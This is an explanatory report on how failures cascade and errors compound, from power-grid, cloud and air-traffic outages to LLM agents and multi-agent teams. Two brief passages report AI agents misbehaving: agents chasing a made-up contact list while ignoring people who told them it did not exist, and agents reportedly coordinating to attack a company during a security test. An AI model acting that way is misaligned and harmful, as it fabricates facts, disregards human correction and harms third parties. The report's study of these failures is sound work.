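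1. Shortly after 2 p.m., the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stopped working. The operators did not realise this for more than an hour.
2. Between about 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three major lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency limit, and the first was at only 44% of its limit.
3. The electricity moved to smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron, and these became overloaded. Sixteen of them eventually failed.
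4. Just before 4:06 p.m., another major line disconnected, although nothing had touched it. A protective relay, a device that cuts off a line when it detects a short circuit, had mistaken the heavy current and low voltage for one.
5. Power surged along other routes, and more relays cut off lines and generators. Within about seven minutes the blackout had reached parts of eight states and Ontario, and more than 500 generating units had shut down.

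At every stage, the fault grew because load shifted to the lines that were still working. The fault had more time to spread because the alarm was silent, and operators who don't know that a line has failed have no reason to reduce the load on the others. The relays then sped up the spread by disconnecting parts of the network. This protected expensive equipment from damage, as intended, but each disconnection shifted more load to the rest of the network.

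The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the relay acted could have prevented the wider blackout, which eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 40 times as much. For an hour, the cascade was slow enough for a person to stop by cutting a modest amount of demand. A few minutes later nobody could have stopped it, so no single value of λ describes both periods.

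General Electric, which had supplied the alarm software, later traced the failure to a *race condition*, a bug that appears only when two processes happen to run in a particular order. The task force blamed untrimmed trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own network, operators who did not know what was happening, and inadequate support from the organisations that oversaw the grid. The alarm software was ordinary software, and AI plays no role in the task force's explanation.

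### The Amazon Web Services failure of October 2025

A race condition also started the failure at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in the company's Northern Virginia region. In its post-mortem, Amazon traced it to the automation that updated the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a widely used database service.

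One program drew up plans for where to send traffic, and three copies of another program put the plans into effect. That night, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was current, but by the time it applied the plan, the plan was long out of date, and it overwrote a newer one. Meanwhile, a second copy had finished applying the newer plan and was deleting old ones. It deleted the plan that the slow copy had just put into use, which removed every address for the database in the region. This left the records in a state that the automation could not repair.

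Amazon ran several copies so that the work could continue if one failed, but this particular race could not have happened with a single copy. The race is a good example of Perrow's point about backups, although with a single copy the work would have stopped if that copy failed.

Engineers restored the addresses by hand at about 2:25 a.m., which removed the original fault. The cascade went on for most of the day:

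- Amazon's system for managing its physical servers relied on the database to keep its claims on them current. Many claims had lapsed during the outage. The system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that some lapsed again before it had finished. Amazon had no established procedure for this, so engineers cut down the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which recovered at 5:28 a.m.
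- Customers could then start new virtual servers again, but a backlog delayed the network settings these servers needed. Health checks found servers that did not respond and took them out of use, then found them working and put them back. The checks themselves became overloaded. Engineers switched off part of this automatic protection at 9:36 a.m.

Customers could start virtual servers normally again at 1:50 p.m., 14 hours after the first fault. Three things had amplified the fault: many services depended on one database, work piled up while that database was down, and health checks treated delays as breakdowns. Fixing the database was not enough because the backlog was itself harmful. The branching model leaves out this effect, since it assumes that a failure does nothing more after triggering others. The post-mortem does not name AI as a cause of any of this.

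### The air traffic network failure of November 2026

The third case began during routine work on a telecommunications network that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on. The contractor L3Harris, which operates the network, was replacing the remaining copper lines with optical fibre. On 13 November 2026, an L3Harris technician was installing a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

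At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the network began to receive 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to FAA figures reported by MeriTalk. Even this low rate was enough to destabilise the old equipment. Radar feeds and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, and the trouble spread to several facilities that handle approaches. The FAA suspected two sources, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The network steadied after L3Harris blocked both.

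The FAA never lost all its radar or communications. Controllers safely landed the nearly 3,500 aircraft that were in the air, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The agency halted departures until 8:15 p.m. because it could no longer trust its data. The ground stop was a successful barrier, as this report uses the term, because it averted a risk of collision, though it led to a very large number of cancelled flights.

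The FAA put the cancellations on 13 November at about 12,462, and cautioned that the ground stop had not caused all of them. Military Aerospace gives a lower figure of 9,132, from the tracking service FlightAware. Over three days the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. Part of this came from a further cascade, because when an aircraft can't leave one city, neither it nor its crew is available in the next.

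#### Three accounts of the cause

On 30 November, L3Harris (2026) attributed the failure to "an incompatibility between two different types of network routers". The company wrote that a recent switch from copper to fibre had made the incompatibility worse, and that the result was a flood of messages. It had asked the router's manufacturer to change the software.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the newly installed device, gave a different account. HPE insisted that the device had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it, Burke (2026) reported in *L3Harris Technologies*. The company also said that the device was not a router but a bridge between old and modern circuits, and that it did not make the router that was awaiting new software. HPE's chief executive added that L3Harris did not need the feature, enabled on the device, that sends one message to many recipients,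 according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*.

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave the fullest account of the sequence in testimony to a House subcommittee on 1 December, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician had tried to install the device on 21 October and failed. When the technician returned on 13 November, he did not know that the fibre line he was connecting had a fault, which kept the device from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line. According to Burke, Bedford also described a "design flaw" that nobody had noticed until three elements combined at once.

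The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that a configuration error had created a data loop and that L3Harris had monitored the network poorly. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reported that he conceded the FAA should have supervised its contractor better. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. Duffy also accused L3Harris of withholding its network logs, which the company disputed.

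These accounts are more compatible than the parties suggest. A device can work exactly as configured and still have the wrong configuration, which may do no harm until the device communicates with an older router that handles its messages differently. The Mars lander Leveson describes failed in much the same way, with every part working as specified. L3Harris and HPE had reason to place the fault elsewhere, and Duffy and Bedford had an interest too, since they were asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system. Bedford's sequence is the best available account, but it isn't settled because his analysis was still preliminary.

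#### What amplified the fault

If Duffy's description of a loop is right, the mechanism differs from load shifting. When a device sends each message to many others and some send it back, one message can produce several more. λ for messages is then above 1, and traffic grows until it reaches the equipment's capacity or someone cuts the loop. That would explain why blocking two sites calmed the network. As a precaution, the FAA had the broadcasting function disabled on about 60 similar devices, which removed one way the flood could restart. The age of the equipment also mattered, as did slow detection, if Duffy is right about the monitoring.

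L3Harris had done this kind of work many times before. Bedford said 3,700 conversions from copper to fibre had been completed, and the government has noted that 68 similar devices had caused no problems. One nationwide ground stop in 3,700 conversions doesn't give the probability that a small error escalates, because nobody has published how many of the other installations went wrong in some minor way. An older case shows how much the outcome can vary. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) describes a 2009 FAA outage that delayed 820 flights, which the inspector general traced to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, one of the companies that later formed L3Harris.

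#### The suspicion of AI

AI came under suspicion within hours. Days earlier, the FAA had begun a national rollout of SMART, an AI system that helps plan air traffic. *Entire US Airspace Shut Down* (Tangermann, 2026) asked whether the timing was a coincidence. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin confirmed that investigators were looking into it. SMART's maker denied any connection.

That evening Duffy ruled out SMART as the cause. He said it gives recommendations to controllers and is not connected to the systems they use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Mullin was more careful, saying only that no evidence of AI interference had been found while the investigation continued. The later explanations from L3Harris, HPE, Bedford and Duffy involve wiring, configuration, equipment and monitoring. As of 2 December, no official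 finding had attributed any part of the failure to AI.

### Where AI could enter the model

In this model, AI matters only if it changes the rate of first faults, the number of parts each failure can reach, or the chance that each of those parts then fails. The last two together make up λ in the formula 1/(1 − λ).

An AI agent that connects two separate systems increases the number of parts a failure can reach. If it doubles that number and changes nothing else, a λ of 0.45 becomes 0.9, and the average cascade grows from 1.8 failures to 10. AI could also lower λ. A monitoring tool that recognised the flood of messages in its first minute and blocked the source would have helped on 13 November, whether it used a trained model or a simple rule.

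These quantities can also move in opposite directions. In the earlier example, an AI-powered replacement cuts first faults from 1,000 a year to 500. If it also raises λ from 0.9 to 0.95, the average cascade doubles to 20 failures and the yearly total stays at 10,000. An operator who tracked only the total would see no difference, but under the same Poisson assumption, cascades of at least 100 failures would increase from about 17 a year to about 21. To detect this, the operator would have to record which failures caused which in both the old and new systems.

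## Errors that build up over a sequence of steps

Errors can build up within a single machine as well as cascade from one part of a system to others. Each step adds a small error, until the machine fails even though no step went badly wrong. This happened to a Patriot missile battery in 1991. Some researchers expect this problem to be worse in AI agents, because an agent's mistakes also change the situation it faces next.

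### The Patriot clock

During the Gulf War, the US Army used Patriot batteries to shoot down Iraqi Scud missiles. When the radar detected a Scud, the battery's computer predicted where the missile would be a moment later, and the system then searched only that part of the sky. The prediction depended on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second and then converted into seconds. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, and the computer worked with only 24 binary digits, so every tenth came out slightly short.

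The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, set out the effect in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992):

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Distance between the predicted and correct position (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The computer lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every tenth of a second it counted. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths, so the error grew to about a third of a second. A Scud flies more than 1.6 kilometres in a second, so the battery looked for the missile hundreds of metres from where it was.

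On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when a Scud missile approached. The battery did not engage the Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The strike also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

Restarting the battery took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the error to zero. The Army had known about the drift for two weeks from Israeli measurements, which showed that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Tracking failed at a shift of 50%, which a battery would reach after about 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that no crew would run a battery for that long. They warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day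 after the attack.

The clock error grew in proportion to running time, so anyone who had measured the drift once could predict the error after any number of hours.

### When a mistake changes the next input

Suppose a model learns to steer a car from recordings of careful drivers, who nearly always keep to the middle of the lane. If the model steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the verge, where the camera shows a view that rarely appears in the recordings. The model is more likely to make mistakes there, which take the car further off course. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. In this case, the model's own mistakes cause the shift.

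A hand-written rule such as "steer back in proportion to the distance from the centre" works the same way everywhere in the lane, so a small error leads to a correction. Hand-written rules can also fail outside the conditions their engineers had in mind, but engineers can usually tell from reading a rule where those conditions end.

The roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much errors can build up in a system that imitates an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong step loses one point, and the learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert would have met. If an error had no effect on later steps, the learner would lose about Tε points more than the expert. In the worst case, one error puts the learner in an unfamiliar situation and it gets every remaining step wrong. The extra loss can then reach T²ε, which grows with the square of the task's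 length. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, Tε is 0.1 points and T²ε is 10.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). They let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, add the answers to the training data and repeat. The learner then makes few errors in the situations its own actions lead to, and the extra loss falls to about Tε. The number of training rounds needed grows with the length of the task. The remedy also assumes that the expert could recover from a single mistake with little extra loss, which isn't true of mistakes that can't be undone, such as driving a car off a cliff.

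T²ε is an upper limit on the damage, so the actual damage may be smaller. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, applies the same reasoning to agents built on large language models (LLMs), whose next decision depends on a record of everything they have done so far, including their mistakes. But the analogy with the car is loose, because language models learn from a vast amount of text that includes people noticing and correcting errors, so a record with a mistake in it may be familiar to them. Only experiments can settle whether these agents get worse after a mistake.

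### Multiplying small chances of error

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, gave a simpler argument in a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability ε of leading away from every correct answer, the chance that n pieces in a row are all right is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

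If ε is 1%, the chance of success is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000.

The formula also applies to systems without AI. A conventional process with 1,000 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of ruining the result, would almost never work either. Engineers avoid this by correcting errors along the way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that computers lose and flip single bits all the time. Error correction still lets people treat digital machines as if they never made mistakes.

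Checks change LeCun's figures just as much. If a check catches and repairs 99% of the errors, 0.01% of steps leave an error behind, and the chance of success after 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 90%. If it catches and repairs 90%, the chance is about 37%. A task ten times as long succeeds equally often only if the share of errors left unrepaired is a tenth as large.

The same formula can support an optimistic conclusion. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses it to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to 50%. The limit is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 690 at 99.9%, and 6,900 at 99.99%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step can therefore make a model useful on tasks ten times as long. Whether (1 − ε)ⁿ justifies pessimism about long tasks depends on how fast the error rate per step, ε, falls,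 which the formula can't predict.

It also assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to undo. The independence assumption is the easiest to doubt. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study in which AI agents work out the tax on sales, notes that an early misclassification can bias the tax rate and exemptions that follow. But dependence between errors can raise or lower the success rate. If an agent processes 100 sales with ten steps each and a 10% error rate per step, it gets about 35 sales completely right when the errors are independent, but 90 when they all fall on the same ten difficult sales.

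### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, a model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

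Yet the chance that Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would still have an 86% chance at that point. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it started from, so wrong totals carrying over don't fully explain the decline.

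The models might have struggled with the length of the record, or their earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of previous turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect when the record contained no errors, so length alone was not their problem. But their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since the likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

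Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, this is strong evidence of cause and effect. In the branching model, the errors within a single run have a spread factor λ. If λ is 0.5, a long run contains about twice as many errors as it would if no error led to another.

But the effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues think this happened because training rewarded correct results over likely continuations, or because the record left out earlier reasoning, which made each answer more independent. Removing old turns from the record helped models that did not reason first, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

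The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed no more than six. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were constant and independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These were the leading models of mid-2025. A conventional program would do the sums without errors, so the test is more useful for studying how errors arise than for deciding whether to give such work to an AI.

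*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on several long tasks, with the method written out in the prompt, and found that the decline in accuracy fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. That would be closer to LeCun's picture than to self-conditioning. However, different mechanisms can produce similar curves, so a good fit is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the record and measures the effect.

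### Whether agents can recover

An agent that notices its mistake can sometimes undo it, for instance when a test shows that its code doesn't run. Recovery is much less reliable without such outside evidence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents and long tasks, reports that language models often fail to improve their reasoning when they try to correct it on their own, and sometimes make it worse. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which they are especially bad at finding. If that is right, better models won't automatically be better at correcting themselves.

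Even evidence from outside the model can lead to more errors. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that send an instruction to a tool, see it fail and then send the same instruction again. It cites Yang (2026), which shows that a second attempt goes wrong more often when the failed attempt is still in the record. Clearing the record resets an agent roughly as a reboot reset the Patriot, but it also removes the information about what went wrong. The remedy in *Feedback That Backfires* keeps the record and prevents the model from producing the exact instruction that just failed.

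*DeLoop* (2026) counts how often agents get stuck repeating an action that keeps giving the same result. Across six models, 59.5% of runs with such a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Part of this gap may exist because hard tasks cause both loops and failures. Additional training reduced the loop rate in one small model from 57.3% to 6.1%.

### A million steps without an error

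If a model's errors are rare and random, asking it the same question several times can help catch them. Meyerson and colleagues applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counted as failure. In earlier experiments, language models had failed after a few hundred moves at most.

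The system works as follows:

1. Each call to the model asks for only one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, but no longer history that could mislead the model.
2. Answers that are very long or in the wrong format are thrown away, because they often come from a model that has become confused.
3. The system keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and then makes that move.

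The model, GPT-4.1-mini, was small and did not reason at length. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

The mathematics of the voting explains why. If the right answer has probability p, has only one rival and needs a lead of k votes, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

A model that errs once in 1,000 attempts would make about 1,000 errors over the puzzle's roughly one million moves. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks stay affordable.

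This refutes the claim that a language model's errors must ruin any sufficiently long task. But the puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, the disks' current positions contain nearly everything needed to choose the next move, and no move is much harder than another. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. When Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few moves were much harder for the model than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

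Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested a puzzle in which such moves are common, Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of n pieces swap places on a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again contained the strategy, and the model gave one move per call. Most moves were easy for OpenAI's o4-mini, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. On those moves, voting makes an error more likely. If the right answer has a 40% chance and its rival 60%, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the right answer's chance of winning to 23%.

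With voting, o4-mini solved the 143-move puzzle in 76% of runs, the 168-move puzzle in 16% and the 195-move puzzle in none. The Towers of Hanoi solution is more than 5,000 times as long as the solution to the 195-move puzzle. Task length is therefore a poor guide to whether errors will ruin a task, because one step that a model consistently gets wrong can matter more than a million steps that it occasionally gets wrong.

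When the votes disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's own method has the model give eight moves at a time, so that it can notice if a move leads to trouble. The method also combines predictions from the current and previous positions. Together, these changes raised success on the 195-move puzzle from zero to 76%. The method restores some of the history that Meyerson and colleagues had removed, which suggests that history can help a model as well as mislead it. Different models struggled with largely different moves, so a mixed group might do better than copies of one model, as long as its members don't make the same errors.

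### Failure rates on longer tasks

Puzzles allow precise experiments, but they differ from the work people give to agents. The research organisation METR tests AI models on software, cybersecurity and other technical tasks, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. Its 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter.

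Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that agents fail more on longer tasks because they have the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

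Ord's model predicts the ratio between the two horizons:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data. He compared the curves by eye and called for a proper statistical test.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fits Ord's theory much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, that 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The model failed more often on short tasks, or succeeded more often on long ones, than the theory predicts.

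#### A falling failure rate or a mixture of tasks

One reading is that agents mostly fail early in a task and become more likely to finish the further they get. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long machines last. Its shape parameter is 1 when the failure rate is constant, above 1 when the rate rises over time and below 1 when it falls. The parameter was below 1 for every AI model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the most advanced ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and withdrew his claim that the rate is constant.

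This did not fully explain Opus 4.5. On newer METR data, its shape parameter was around 0.6, similar to that of other agents. At that value, the 80% horizon should be 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which would be 44 minutes for a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. Ord said he was puzzled and suspected that there was too little data on any single model.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also explain the mismatch. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within every task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the rest. Over the whole set, its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes and its 50% horizon is about two hours, a ratio of 0.18. Nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easier half, so its failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task. Outage records for power lines show a similar effect because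 they combine calm and stormy days.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if the ratio on METR's type of curve is below a quarter, the curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. If the measurement is accurate, Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 is therefore good evidence against one constant rate for all tasks, but it is no evidence about how the risk changes during a task.

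#### What repeated runs add

Zhao proposes looking at repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all four-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two attempts at the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the others, both attempts succeed 50% of the time. Agreement between attempts therefore measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for the agent. The more they differ, the more the mixture flattens the overall curve of success against task length, and the more steeply success must fall with length once that effect is removed.

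Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence in the main analyses that failure rates fall as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in the original data, the estimates suggested that failure rates rise, as they would if errors compounded. The pattern is less clear in the newer data, where nine of the ten leading models showed a rise when Zhao combined all the tasks, but none of the ten did on tasks with measured human completion times, and none of six did on tasks with estimated times. Each group is a smaller sample, which makes a rise harder to detect, but combining the groups may also have created a rise that exists in neither.

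The method also assumes that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty, which the data can't confirm. It treats a long task as a short one that goes on for longer, but if every part of a long task is harder, success would fall steeply with length even if an agent's mistakes never led to new ones. To tell whether harder parts or earlier mistakes caused the fall, researchers would have to stop the same task at several points, run it repeatedly and plant errors along the way, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums.

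The disagreement matters most for work that needs high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant failure rate would give a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 would give about 15 seconds. METR's own curve type fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Hamilton estimated that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell such curves apart at very low failure rates, and METR's original set contained 170.

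## Errors passed between interacting programs and AI agents

An error in one AI agent can ruin that agent's task. If another program acts on the agent's output, the error can spread, even when every program works as designed. This happened in stock markets long before anyone connected AI agents to each other.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered, all within about half an hour. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the two US market regulators, published their explanation that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large US companies:

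1. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts. Their programs avoid holding large positions, so they soon began to sell.
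3. As trading volume rose, the fund company's program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.
4. The high-frequency programs were by then trading mostly with each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
5. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover.

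The 9% rule increased sales as trading volume rose, on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the rule calls for selling 900. If fast programs then trade the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the rule calls for selling 2,700, although no more investors want to buy. The company had previously made a sale of similar size over more than five hours, using some manual trading and programs that considered price and time. This sale took about 20 minutes.

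The halt stopped the fall in the E-Mini by pausing trading for everyone at once, but the trouble had already reached individual shares. Many firms' trading systems paused separately when prices moved sharply, which made the feedback worse by removing buyers. Some orders then matched placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares traded for one cent or for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

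The blame placed on the one large sale is disputed. The exchange's operator objected to the emphasis on it, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that day that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. Feedback between the programs still occurred, and the regulators' explanation does not depend on any program learning from data.

### How one agent's error becomes another's input

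A much smaller case occurred in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

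Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, use this case to show how a false statement can become an accepted fact. They describe a simpler pattern too, in which one agent produces a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid input. Their framework lists several conditions that make this more likely:

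- Agents pass each other free text, which leaves room for missing or misread information.
- Nobody checks the final result against the original request, even if each agent checks its own part.
- Language models tend to go along with the apparent consensus of other agents.
- The agents use the same underlying model and so have the same blind spots.

Any automated system or office could lack a final check. Free text and the tendency to agree are more closely tied to language models, although both also cause problems in human teams.

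Conventional programs usually exchange data in fixed formats. Reid and colleagues give the example of an assistant that asks a booking agent to arrange a trip to Sydney. If the request is free text and leaves out the departure airport, the booking agent may assume the traveller is leaving from head office. If the request is a form with a required field for the departure airport, the booking can't proceed until someone fills it in.

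A properly completed form can still contain a wrong answer, however. If the assistant enters the wrong airport, the booking still goes ahead. The one-cent share trades of 2010 were properly formatted too. Programmers can add further checks, such as a limit on how far a price may move, but only for errors they have thought of. A language model might detect that a traveller who lives in Melbourne has no reason to fly from Perth, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. AI can therefore make an error more or less likely to spread, depending on how often the receiving agent checks whether the information it receives makes sense.

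AI agents can pass on behaviour as well as false information. According to METR, many OpenAI agents exchanged messages during a security test in July 2026 and joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Systems of connected AI agents were still uncommon in business in mid-2026. The companies Reid and colleagues consulted rarely linked agents on purpose, except in coding tools where one agent gives parts of a job to several others. Many customer-service systems had only one agent active at a time, and each agent received the whole original request. Most evidence on how errors pass between agents therefore comes from experiments.

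### Do teams of agents amplify errors?

The best-known figures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. The study tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the structures had the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget.

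In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. Agents in a *decentralised* team debate each other. A *hybrid* team has a coordinator and some direct contact between agents.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Failure rate compared with one agent | Reported error amplification |
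|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The 17.2 for independent teams in the last column is an estimate of how much extra computing work coordination failures cause, based on records of the runs. It can't mean that these teams give 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed on 53% of tasks, and a team that failed on all of them would fail only 1.9 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio for wrong answers at about 1.1 to 1.3. The third column, calculated from their average success rates, suggests that three of the four structures made almost no difference overall.

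The agents in an independent team send each other no messages, so an error can't spread from one to another. It goes straight into the combined answer because nothing compares the agents' work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) calculates the effect from probability alone. If any single error ruins the result, the earlier formula for a long sequence of steps applies, with agents in place of steps. A team of four agents that each err 1% of the time would fail about 3.9% of the time. A coordinator that caught three-quarters of the errors would reduce this to about 1%. The same calculation applies to four clerks and a supervisor, as long as their errors are independent.

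Kim and colleagues also tested whether their amplification figures helped predict success after accounting for other features of the teams and tasks. They found no clear effect (p = 0.66). The test was weak, since each team structure had the same amplification value for every task, but the result does not support the idea that spreading errors explain why some teams do badly.

The task mattered far more. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where several agents could research different aspects of a company at once. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent teams did 70% worse. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, both unnecessary steps, and only the third agent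 did useful work. Teams and single agents had the same computing budget, so every message left less for the task, and much of the loss may have come from wasted effort.

Kim and colleagues used the same models across structures, so their results are good evidence that structure affects how well AI agents perform. Because they did not test conventional programs, the results can't show whether AI agents pass on more errors than such programs would.

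### Teams with one faulty agent

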